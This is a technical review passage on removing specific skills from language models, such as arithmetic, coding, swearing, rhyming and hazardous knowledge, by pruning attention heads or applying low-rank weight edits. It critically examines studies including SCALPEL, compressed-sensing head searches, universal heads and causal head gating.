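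Pruning attention was also safer than pruning feed-forward neurons. In Llama 2 7B, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the units inside attention heads reduced toxic replies from 1.5% to zero and lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam by 0.6 points. Removing another 0.5% of each could reduce the MMLU score to 0% and raise perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots never saw such a collapse when they pruned attention alone, and they attribute it to the loss of a few critical feed-forward neurons.

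### Low-rank changes instead of whole modules

All these methods assume that a skill has its own components. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue that this is usually false. A component, such as a head or a layer, can serve several skills, so removing it harms them all. A skill can also depend on many components, so removing a few leaves much of it in place.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's stories resemble those of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, and in Wernicke's it is fluent but makes little sense. Each search targeted only one disorder, but the sets for the two disorders shared a median of 54% of their heads. In the 50 sets with at least two heads, removing any one head alone was not enough to produce the impairment.

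*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that pruning redundant heads made three models reproduce 44–94% less memorized text. Different pruning objectives selected different heads but had a similar effect, which suggests that memorization is spread over many heads.

Fu and colleagues therefore leave every component in place and make a small change to its weights. For a weight matrix $W$, the change is the product of two thin matrices:

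$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A .$$

With $r = 2$, the setting they mostly use, $A$ measures the input along two directions and $B$ adds to the output along two directions. Inputs with no component along the first two pass through unchanged. A head could therefore lose the part of its work that serves translation and keep the rest, at least if the two parts use different directions.

Training finds the directions. Each example has a prompt, a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$, such as the French and Spanish for "hello" when the prompt asks for French. Training lowers

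$$\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-),$$

along with a penalty on how much the change affects ordinary text, and two smaller penalties that keep it weak and concentrated. The aim is a model that can't tell right from wrong on this one task.

Fu and colleagues compared the result with those of eight other methods for finding important components in Llama 3.2 1B. Each method could alter the ten components it ranked highest, and the other eight did so by adding noise. The general score, an average over 24 kinds of task, was 0.50 in the intact model, whose perplexity was 11.1. For each task, the table shows the one of these eight methods that caused the largest accuracy drop.

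| Skill to remove | SCALPEL: accuracy drop (points) | Perplexity | General score | Best rival: accuracy drop | Perplexity | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 11.2 | 0.49 | 18 | 12.3 | 0.45 |
| Common sense | 21 | 11.2 | 0.47 | 18 | 27.1 | 0.18 |
| Naming the indirect object | 43 | 11.2 | 0.49 | 38 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Moral judgement | 28 | 11.1 | 0.50 | 25 | 16.6 | 0.38 |
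| Analogies | 20 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 11 | 15.3 | 0.38 |

The low-rank change removed slightly more of each skill and did far less harm elsewhere. Only the second difference is convincing, because the test sets have just 20 to 40 questions and the two-point advantage on translation amounts to about one question.

Pruning worked less well in a wider test on 24 skills. On average, accuracy on the target skill fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, and the general score fell from 0.497 to 0.472. Arithmetic accuracy fell from 100% to zero with no rise in perplexity. But removing common sense lowered the general score to 0.379, and removing language generation raised perplexity to 50.6. Spatial reasoning improved slightly when it was the target.

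The score of zero on arithmetic is suspicious. In the main comparison, an answer counts as right if the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that had simply lost arithmetic would score about 50%. If the wider test used the same rule, a model that scores zero gives the wrong answer a higher probability every time, which it could hardly do without retaining some information about the right one. The training objective, as written in the paper, allows this because it keeps falling even after the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. Some of the paper's examples of the name task show such a reversal.

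### What the comparison leaves open for heads

None of the eight baselines compared with SCALPEL removes a chosen set of heads. Most score layers, and Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers but 512 heads, so adding noise to ten of the top components is much less precise than switching off ten heads. The baselines also select their targets once, without accounting for side effects, while SCALPEL is trained to limit side effects from the start. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefits of low-rank changes from those of training. A fairer baseline would put a gate on every head, as Voita and colleagues did, and train the gates with the same penalty on ordinary text that SCALPEL uses.

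Removing a few heads was selective in at least one case. Bair and colleagues switched off five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered its GSM8K score by 48.4 points but its general performance by only 1.1. Selective removal is also consistent with theory. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves, for a simplified attention model, that ordinary training can put features on which two tasks conflict into one particular head.

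These results are compatible with whole-head pruning working poorly in Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments. Their method ranks heads by activity and removes a percentage of them, so it could easily miss a few heads that matter only for code if other heads are more active on it. Code is also a much broader target than the school maths problems in GSM8K.

### Whether the skill comes back after fine-tuning

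If a developer prunes a skill from a model and releases the weights, the skill may return when anyone trains the model further. Pochinkov and Schoots hoped that pruning would remove a skill more thoroughly than methods that teach a model to suppress it. They did not test this because retraining large models is expensive. Fu and colleagues do not report testing it either.

Apparently no one has published an experiment that removes only the heads behind a particular skill and then tries to retrain that skill. Livertovsky and colleagues used a similar method when they retrained BERT after pruning it, but they kept the most important heads, so their results can't show how a model recovers from losing them.

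The nearest result from neuron pruning is discouraging. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed the half of DistilBERT's neurons most closely tied to place names. The model's score for recognizing names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but two passes over the training data brought it back to 0.915. Relearning the task took two-thirds as long as learning it originally, which had taken three passes.

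*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports a similar result in a model built from separate feed-forward modules called experts. After the experts that mattered for grammar were damaged and the undamaged ones were retrained on grammar examples, the model scored 98.9% on grammar, higher than before the damage.

For attention heads, the best evidence is indirect and comes from GPT-2 small on the name task. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) corrupted the name-mover heads instead of removing them, by fine-tuning the model on sentences in which John gives the drink to John. After five passes over this data, the average margin in favour of the right name fell from 3.55 to −11.06. Training on correct sentences then restored the original mechanism in the same heads and made it stronger than before.

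A deleted head can't recover in this way, because its weights are gone. But Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the undamaged model on correct sentences, and one of the backup name movers became a full name mover as its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. If the skill reappeared after someone pruned the three original name movers and fine-tuned the model, it would most likely be in the backups.

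A removed skill is harder to retrain if the developer chooses which part of the model will hold it before training starts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved parts. The reserved parts were switched off for some of the other articles, so the model learned to work without them. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero.

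Fine-tuning then took 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of one that had learned biology normally, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. After RMU, a method that makes a finished model unlearn by further training, 13 million tokens were enough. Reserving parts of the model meant that it needed about 5% more computation to learn everything else equally well. Because the heads and neurons were removed together, it is unclear from this experiment how much of the lasting effect was due to the heads.

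## Removing arithmetic, coding, swearing and rhyming

Pochinkov and Schoots ranked heads by how active they were, and removing whole heads was less selective than removing any other component they tried. Bair and colleagues ranked heads by how much accuracy fell without them, and their removals were far more selective. They zeroed five heads at a time in six chat models, three from Llama and three from Qwen 2.5. The models have 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads.

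Bair and colleagues looked for task-specific heads, whose removal sharply lowers one skill and barely changes unrelated ones. The maths tests are GSM8K, a set of word problems, and Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations. The coding tests are HumanEval and the similar MBPP. The researchers wrote their own tests for swearing and rhyming. The swearing test has 12 prompts, such as a request for swear words to filter out of a website, and compares the number of profanities in the answers with the number from the intact model. The rhyming test has 113 prompts, scored with the help of a pronouncing dictionary.

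### Searching with random subsets

A greedy search switches off each head in turn, keeps off the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats this until five heads are off. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 5,120 tests of the model. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 or 200 tests per skill with compressed sensing, a family of methods that use a few measurements to recover a signal that is mostly zeros.

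Each test switches off a random subset of heads, usually 1–5% of them, and records the model's accuracy. If $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when head $j$ is off in test $i$ and 0 otherwise, the method assumes that the accuracy $y_i$ is roughly

$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the intact model's accuracy and $x_j$ is the change from removing head $j$. There are far fewer tests than heads, so many sets of $x_j$ fit the data. A Lasso regression chooses among them by adding a penalty on the total size of the effects. Over $M$ tests, it finds

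$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j| .$$

The five heads with the most negative $\hat{x}_j$ are the candidates for removal.

Take an invented model with six heads and an accuracy of 80 when intact:

| Heads off | Accuracy | Prediction if head 5 is worth 40 points | Prediction if heads 1 and 4 are worth 40 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
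| 1, 3, 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Accuracy fell in the two tests with head 5 off and stayed normal in the third. Head 5 alone would explain these results, but heads 1 and 4 together would explain them equally well. The regression returns head 5 only because it penalizes larger total effects, and the total is 40 for head 5 but 80 for heads 1 and 4. The result therefore depends on the assumption that few heads matter, rather than on the data. A fourth test with heads 1, 2 and 4 off would distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy would be 80 if head 5 is responsible and 0 if heads 1 and 4 are.

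In theory, if $k$ of $N$ heads matter, the number of tests required grows with $k \log(N/k)$. For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 times some constant. The actual searches leave little margin. The GSM8K search in Llama 3.1 8B used 100 tests with 2% of heads off in each, so each head was off in only about two tests, along with about 19 others each time.

The search is noisy. Bair and colleagues removed each head in this model individually to find the two whose removal did the most damage. Over three repetitions, a search with 100 tests found an average of one of these two heads. Tripling the number of tests increased the average drop on GSM8K from 40.6 to 52.4 points.

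The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost when each method chose the five heads:

| Skill | Greedy search (5,120 tests) | Each head tested once (1,024) | Random subsets (100–200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Random subsets do about as well as testing each head once, except on rhyming, where the greedy search found a much more damaging set. The savings are smaller than they appear in the table, because using random subsets also requires finding a suitable number of tests and share of heads to switch off. The paper recommends starting with three values of each and trying every combination. If no results are reused, that takes 1,800 tests, more than testing each head once.

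The regression also assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up, which was not true of GPT-2's name movers and their backups. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) also finds that a head's role can depend on the other heads. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead fit decision trees to the results of random ablations, because trees can represent a head that matters only when another one is off. They pruned Llama 3.1 8B within groups of three layers, and the pruned models answered history questions more accurately than models pruned with a Lasso regression or the best of 5,000 random subsets.

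Bair and colleagues report that their method tied with ProxySPEX at finding five maths heads. Removing the heads found with 500 ProxySPEX tests lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, and removing those found with 300 tests of their own method lowered it by 41.1. But they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original number of tests and restricted it to layers 14–16, where the two most important maths heads are. Assuming that heads' effects add up may be good enough for finding a few strong heads, whereas Butler's team had to choose among many weaker ones.

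### What five heads are worth

The table gives the loss on the target skill in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three repetitions. The loss in general performance, in brackets, is the average over four tests: HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
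|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 (1.0 ± 0.2) | 6.9 ± 1.1 (1.2 ± 0.2) | 73.0 ± 25.0 (1.5 ± 0.5) | 32.7 ± 7.7 (0.5 ± 0.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 (1.3 ± 1.2) | 10.4 ± 5.9 (1.0 ± 0.8) | 36.0 ± 16.0 (1.2 ± 0.9) | 20.1 ± 16.3 (0.7 ± 0.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 (1.0 ± 0.8) | 11.7 ± 3.8 (0.7 ± 1.1) | 80.0 ± 6.0 (0.5 ± 0.2) | 18.3 ± 4.5 (2.7 ± 0.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 (0.7 ± 0.2) | 49.0 ± 4.3 (1.8 ± 0.4) | 21.8 ± 7.2 (0.1 ± 0.6) | 17.4 ± 1.3 (0.6 ± 0.2) |
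| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 (1.0 ± 0.7) | 34.9 ± 4.1 (3.7 ± 2.3) | 61.2 ± 29.7 (0.3 ± 0.2) | 27.7 ± 10.3 (3.6 ± 2.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 (0.2 ± 0.1) | 36.0 ± 0.0 (2.2 ± 0.1) | 32.6 ± 30.2 (1.4 ± 1.1) | 30.1 ± 10.7 (2.6 ± 0.8) |

The maths result is the most convincing. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. It lowered scores on the four general tests by about 1.1 points, so the maths heads did no more general damage than random ones. On the selectivity measure from the first section, with these four tests as controls, the maths heads score 39.6 and random heads 4.9. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with averages lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points, nearly as much as replacing them with zeros. But Bair and colleagues report random removals for this model only, and not for swearing or rhyming.

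The effect on coding differs sharply between the two model families. The Llama models lost about a fifth of their MBPP scores. Removing the first head from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score by only 1.4 points, so no single head seems crucial. The Qwen models lost more than 90% of their scores, and the largest model's score fell from 36.0 to exactly zero in every repetition. A model scores zero if it can no longer program or if it writes good code in a form that the test can't run. Examples of the model's answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

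The swearing results are the least reliable. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average loss. The test has only 12 prompts, and half of them were also used to choose the heads. A model that refuses, or replaces letters with asterisks, scores as if it had forgotten the words, so the heads might affect its willingness to swear rather than its vocabulary. Removing one first-layer head from Llama 3.2 3B increased swearing by 40%.

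In Llama 3.1 8B, all four versions of the search ranked L11H2 (head 2 in layer 11, counting both from zero) first for swearing, and removing it alone reduced the count by 82%. All four also selected one coding head, L24H31, and one rhyming head, L0H29. Most of the other heads on these lists differed between versions, so a list of five "swearing heads" probably contains one important head and several selected by chance.

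### Two heads that fetch the numbers

If the maths heads served only GSM8K, for example by handling its answer format, removing them should leave the bare calculations in Arithmetic intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did not:

| Heads chosen with | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on Arithmetic | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Arithmetic | 37.2 ± 3.2 | 67.2 ± 4.6 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |

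The coding heads transferred too. Those chosen with MBPP cost 15.9 points on HumanEval, slightly more than on MBPP itself.

The two maths lists share two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, and removing only these lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already identified both heads in the earlier Llama 3 8B. The study gave the model prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output at a time with its output on a different sum, and measured how far this shifted the probabilities towards the other sum's answer. Only a few heads had a large effect. At the equals sign, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and a third head, L2H2, to the operator. Each head copies this information to the final position.

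Feed-forward neurons do the calculation, not the attention heads. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal vectors, and these succeeded only at the last position and from about layer 16 onwards. There, feed-forward neurons together apply many rough rules. One neuron, for instance, becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Several neurons raise the logit of the correct number at once, though none of them identifies it alone.

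To check how many heads this takes, they kept the feed-forward layers and a few heads, and replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average. With six heads, the model kept about 97% of its performance on addition, subtraction and division, measured by the correct answer's logit. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. One of those 20, L13H18, is also among the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues removed.

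Removing L16H21 and L15H13 therefore stops the feed-forward layers from getting the numbers they need, as in the "17 + 25 =" example in the first section. A model without these heads might also fail at other tasks that require fetching two numbers, such as deciding which of two prices is higher. None of the four general tests focuses on such tasks, so the small general loss is little evidence of whether the model can still do them.

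Other work supports this account of the heads. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) finds that some heads attend almost entirely to the numbers in a calculation and others almost entirely to the operator. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks the attention of Llama 3.1 8B into smaller units, some of which also fetch particular numbers during simple arithmetic.

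The smallest Llama model is different. Removing its GSM8K heads lowered GSM8K from 32.9% to 10.1%, but Arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%, and none of its GSM8K heads are also Arithmetic heads. The GSM8K heads must contribute something other than arithmetic to word problems, perhaps reading the question or keeping a written solution on track. Without the Arithmetic results, they could be mistaken for maths heads.

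### Universal heads

The search sometimes returned heads whose removal damaged many tasks at once. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and in the two larger Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. The changes after removing each of the three in Llama 3.1 8B, in points, were:

| Head removed | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Swearing | Rhyming |
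|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −25.6 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −12.5 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −58.4 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −13.6 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | −16.7 | +0.8 |

Removing a single head out of 1,024, L1H29, can reduce both maths and coding scores to almost nothing. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP it kept writing the same function, a test for prime numbers, whatever the question was. On HumanEval it produced only repeated backticks, the punctuation marks that usually surround code. The maths and coding scores were low because the model could no longer write coherently at any length.

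The three "universal" heads are not needed for every task, however. Rhyming survived the removal of each of them, perhaps because it requires only short answers. MMLU performance survived the removal of L1H31, even though HellaSwag, also multiple choice, fell by 48 points.

### Hazardous knowledge and answering multiple-choice questions

A developer might prefer to remove dangerous knowledge instead of arithmetic. Bair and colleagues tried this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. The other search methods did not produce large losses either.

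In the two smaller Llama models, removal seemed to work far better. Deleting one first-layer head from the 3-billion-parameter model, L0H14, had these effects:

| Test | Intact (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | −41.1 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | −20.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | −36.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | −1.5 |
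| GSM8K | 65.7 | −1.3 |

All three WMDP scores fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. MMLU, a control that covers subjects such as history and law, collapsed as well. Without that control, the result would have looked like an almost perfect removal of hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head has to do with the format of the questions. In the usual setup, the model answers WMDP and MMLU questions with a letter, whereas the program scores ARC and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. A head that helps match letters to options would explain the pattern. The model may still be able to state the facts in response to an open question.

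The same model contains a head with nearly the opposite effect. Removing L0H23 lowers HellaSwag by 37.6 points and MMLU by 0.3, whereas removing L0H14 lowers HellaSwag by 1.5 and MMLU by 36.7. This is the clearest double dissociation in the paper's results, but it is between two multiple-choice tests rather than two of the skills the study set out to find.

The published lists of heads also contain errors. The WMDP heads listed for Llama 3.2 3B include one in layer 31, but the model has only 28 layers. The rows are copies of those for the 8-billion-parameter model. The same model's coding list includes L0H16. Removing that head alone lowers the MMLU score by 35.9 points, yet the reported drop from removing the coding heads is one point, so the list is very unlikely to come from the runs behind the averages. Anyone reusing the heads should repeat the search.

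### How selective the removals were

Bair and colleagues write that the heads they find are highly specific, even though their search doesn't look for heads that affect only one task. This is true only after they filter out the universal heads. The filtering is reasonable for someone who wants to remove one skill, but it means the specificity is partly a result of selection. They could instead run the general tests on the same random subsets and rank heads by the difference between the two effects, much as Pochinkov and Schoots compared a forget dataset with a retain dataset.

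The four general tests are also weak controls for skills that require writing, because the model only chooses among given answers. Bair and colleagues write in a summary for lay readers that the ability to generate fluent text stays intact, but none of the four tests measures that. GSM8K scores can also collapse from general damage that multiple-choice tests miss, as they did when Sok and colleagues pruned Qwen3 4B. Random removals make general damage an unlikely explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, but no such control is available for the Qwen models.

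The best controls would be the other skills in the study. If removing the maths heads left coding intact, and vice versa, that would be a double dissociation between two skills that both require writing. The appendix has tables with a column for every skill, but the cells that would show how removing one skill's heads affects another skill are blank.

Those blanks matter because of a universal head in Qwen 2.5 14B, L0H27. Removing it lowers coding by 44.5 points, maths by 19.7 and the general average by only 1.9. Removing the five heads that the paper presents as specific to coding in this model lowers the general average slightly more, by 2.2 points. On coding and the four general tests alone, L0H27 would look like a coding head, so some of the five could also be universal heads.

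The lists overlap as well. In Qwen 2.5 7B, L0H25 is among the top five heads for both maths and rhyming. In Llama 3.1 8B, L14H12 is on the lists for swearing and rhyming, although Nikankin and colleagues placed a head with the same number in the circuits for addition and subtraction. Some of this must be noise in the search, since only the first one or two heads on a list are reliable.

Averaging the general tests also hides larger losses on individual tests. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the coding heads lowered the HellaSwag score by 9.1 points and removing the rhyming heads lowered it by 9.9, though the average general loss was below 4 points in both cases. The evidence for selective removal is strong for maths in Llama 3.1 8B, where there are two datasets, a random control and a known mechanism. It is much weaker for coding in the Qwen models, despite the larger losses in coding.

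### Whether larger models localize more

Bair and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that removing five heads does more damage in larger models. They argue that larger models have more room for specialization and so concentrate skills in fewer heads. But Qwen 2.5 14B lost fewer points than a smaller Qwen model in four of eight comparisons. On GSM8K, it lost 23.3 points, while the 7B model lost 60.5 and the 3B model lost 31.7.

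A model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose, so the share of the original score that disappeared is a fairer measure:

| Model | GSM8K (% of score lost) | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 | 21 | 73 | 79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62 | 23 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 20 | 80 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50 | 91 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73 | 93 | 61 | 71 |
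| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51 | 100 | 33 | 53 |

Among the Llama models, the share lost on maths and rhyming shrinks as the models grow. Among the Qwen models, only the share lost on coding rises steadily with size, starting at 91% in the smallest model.

However, the share of heads removed supports the claim. Five heads are 1% of the smallest model's heads and 0.3% of the largest one's, so if both models lose equally, a smaller share of the larger model's heads carries the skill. The Qwen scores may also be unreliable. The intact 14-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% on GSM8K, while its 3-billion-parameter relative scored 63.5%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so it may have lost points for the format of its answers. The data can't show whether the claim is true, because there are only three models per family and the results vary so much between repetitions.

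### Removing reasoning heads

The results for harder mathematics are much less orderly. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park and colleagues looked for heads that become important when a model learns to reason at length. They compared Qwen maths models with versions trained on step-by-step solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They traced the heads with a gradient score similar to Michel and colleagues', but averaged along a path between two inputs. They counted a head as a reasoning head if this method found it in the trained model but not in the original.

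The answer began differently in the two inputs, for example with "Okay, so I have this problem" in one and "To determine the molecular" in the other. The trace may therefore have picked up heads for writing style along with heads for reasoning.

They then zeroed about five to ten reasoning heads in the trained models and, for comparison, a similar number of heads that the trace had found only in the original model. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a graduate-level science test. All scores are percentages.

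| Trained model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| 1.5B, original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| 7B, original model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |

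In the smaller model, removing the reasoning heads lowered every score, but removing the other set lowered the AMC and GPQA scores more. In the larger model, removing the reasoning heads improved three of the four scores, so there is no sign that the model depends on them. Its rise from 40.0 to 53.3 on AIME 2024 may be partly luck, because the test has only 30 problems and the rise amounts to about four more solved.

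Removing other sets of heads caused performance to collapse. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on worked solutions and traced the heads that emerged. Ablating about ten of these reduced the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56.0 to 0.1. All the tests in this experiment were mathematical, so the results can't show whether the model lost its ability to reason or stopped producing usable text. Removing the TriviaQA heads had done as much damage to a model of the same size.

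Removing heads can also improve a model's score on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. With the reasoning turned off, the trace identified many additional heads, and zeroing some of them raised four of five scores, including AIME 2024 from 30.0 to 36.6. But when Park and colleagues let the model try each AIME 2024 problem up to 64 times, the intact version solved more of them. They suggest that the extra heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model explore different solutions over many attempts.

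The two studies chose their heads differently, which probably explains much of the contrast. Bair and colleagues selected heads whose removal had lowered accuracy, so a loss on the target test was almost guaranteed. A gradient trace only predicts which heads matter, and the prediction can be wrong. The choice between replacing outputs with zeros or averages also mattered more for the reasoning heads. When Park and colleagues used averages for five heads in a pilot on AMC, the score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether the five were reasoning heads or came from the original model.

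## Heads whose role depends on which other heads remain

In *Causal Head Gating*, Andrew Nam and colleagues at Princeton University adjust all of a model's heads together, so the role they measure for each head depends on the settings of the others. The regression that Bair and colleagues used assumes instead that each head has one fixed effect. Nam and colleagues found that most heads help with a task under some settings of the other heads, but often only a few help under every setting.

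### One gate per head, fitted twice

Each head $h$ gets a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Voita and colleagues also trained gates, but they let other weights adapt at the same time, whereas Nam and colleagues freeze the model and train only the gates. For prompts $x$ with correct continuations $y$, they minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h), \qquad \sigma^{-1}(G_h) = \log \frac{G_h}{1 - G_h}.$$

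The first term falls as the gated model gets better at predicting the correct text. The second depends only on how open the gates are. A positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate open, and a negative one pushes them all shut. The paper keeps this push weak by clipping it, so it should determine whether a gate opens or shuts only if the head makes little difference to the predictions.

One fit alone would be ambiguous. If training pushes gates shut and a gate closes, the head may be harmful or may do nothing. If training pushes gates open and a gate stays open, the head may be useful or may do nothing. Nam and colleagues therefore train the gates without any push, then continue from that point twice, once with a push towards keeping heads ($G^+$) and once with a push towards dropping them ($G^-$). Three heads with made-up values show how the two results combine:

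| Head (invented) | Gate when pushed open, $G^+$ | Gate when pushed shut, $G^-$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.94 | Facilitating |
| B | 0.08 | 0.03 | Interfering |
| C | 0.96 | 0.05 | Irrelevant |

Head A stays open even when pushed to close, so the task depends on it. Its facilitation score, $G^-$, is 0.94. Head B stays closed even when pushed to open, so the model predicts better without it, and its interference score, $1 - G^+$, is 0.92. Head C opens or closes as pushed, which gives it an irrelevance score, $G^+(1 - G^-)$, of 0.91.

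The experiments tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, commonsense questions, and maths problems with written solutions. To check the head labels, the researchers started from the $G^+$ gates and switched off up to 50 heads in order of score. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and removing interfering heads made it more likely until those ran out. Removing irrelevant heads made almost no difference. This confirms that the labels predict how removing heads affects the probability of the correct text, which the gates were also trained on, but a change in that probability doesn't always change the model's answer.

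### Different heads in every fit

On average, 26% of heads facilitated syntax, 27% common sense and 53% maths, counting scores of at least 0.5. The same head often got different labels when Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one fit. The table shows the percentage of heads that facilitated each task in all ten fits and in at least one.

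| Model | Syntax: all / any | Common sense: all / any | Maths: all / any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 / 72.1 | 3.9 / 56.6 | 38.3 / 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 / 67.9 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 24.6 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.7 / 72.8 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.3 / 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 / 68.5 | 18.7 / 60.3 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

The labels aren't random, though, because some heads are much more likely to be picked than others. If each fit picked a random quarter of the heads for syntax, ten fits would pick about 95% of heads at least once and almost none every time. The actual figures are about 70% and 1%.

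Some heads even help syntax in one fit and interfere with it in another. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one fit and 57.2% interfered in at least one. Those shares total 129%, so at least 29% of heads did both. The same calculation puts the overlap at 19% or more in each of the other three models. Almost no head interfered with syntax in every fit, so calling a head harmful would be misleading without saying which other heads were on.

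Redundancy can explain why a head is facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in the next. If two heads do the same work, a fit that favours dropping heads can turn off either one but not both, and which one stays on depends on chance. A switch from helping to hurting needs another explanation. The head may partly cancel what another head writes, as GPT-2's negative name movers do, so it could help while the other head is on and hurt once that head is off.

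Because of this variation, Nam and colleagues used each head's highest facilitation score over several fits when they compared their method with an older one. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, they copied heads' outputs between prompts to find the function vector heads, and these had higher facilitation scores than the others.

### Several subsets that each suffice

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several subsets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Removing one subset would then leave the skill in place. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the sufficient subsets and the skill works whenever at least one of them is complete, removing a set $R$ destroys the skill only if

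$$R \cap S_k \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } k .$$

Suppose a model can perform a skill using any one of three sets of heads, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} or {4, 6, 7}. Removing heads 1, 2 and 3 leaves the last set complete, so the skill survives. Removing only heads 1 and 4 eliminates the skill, because every set contains at least one of them. An engineer who finds one of these sets and deletes it may therefore remove more heads than necessary without removing the skill.

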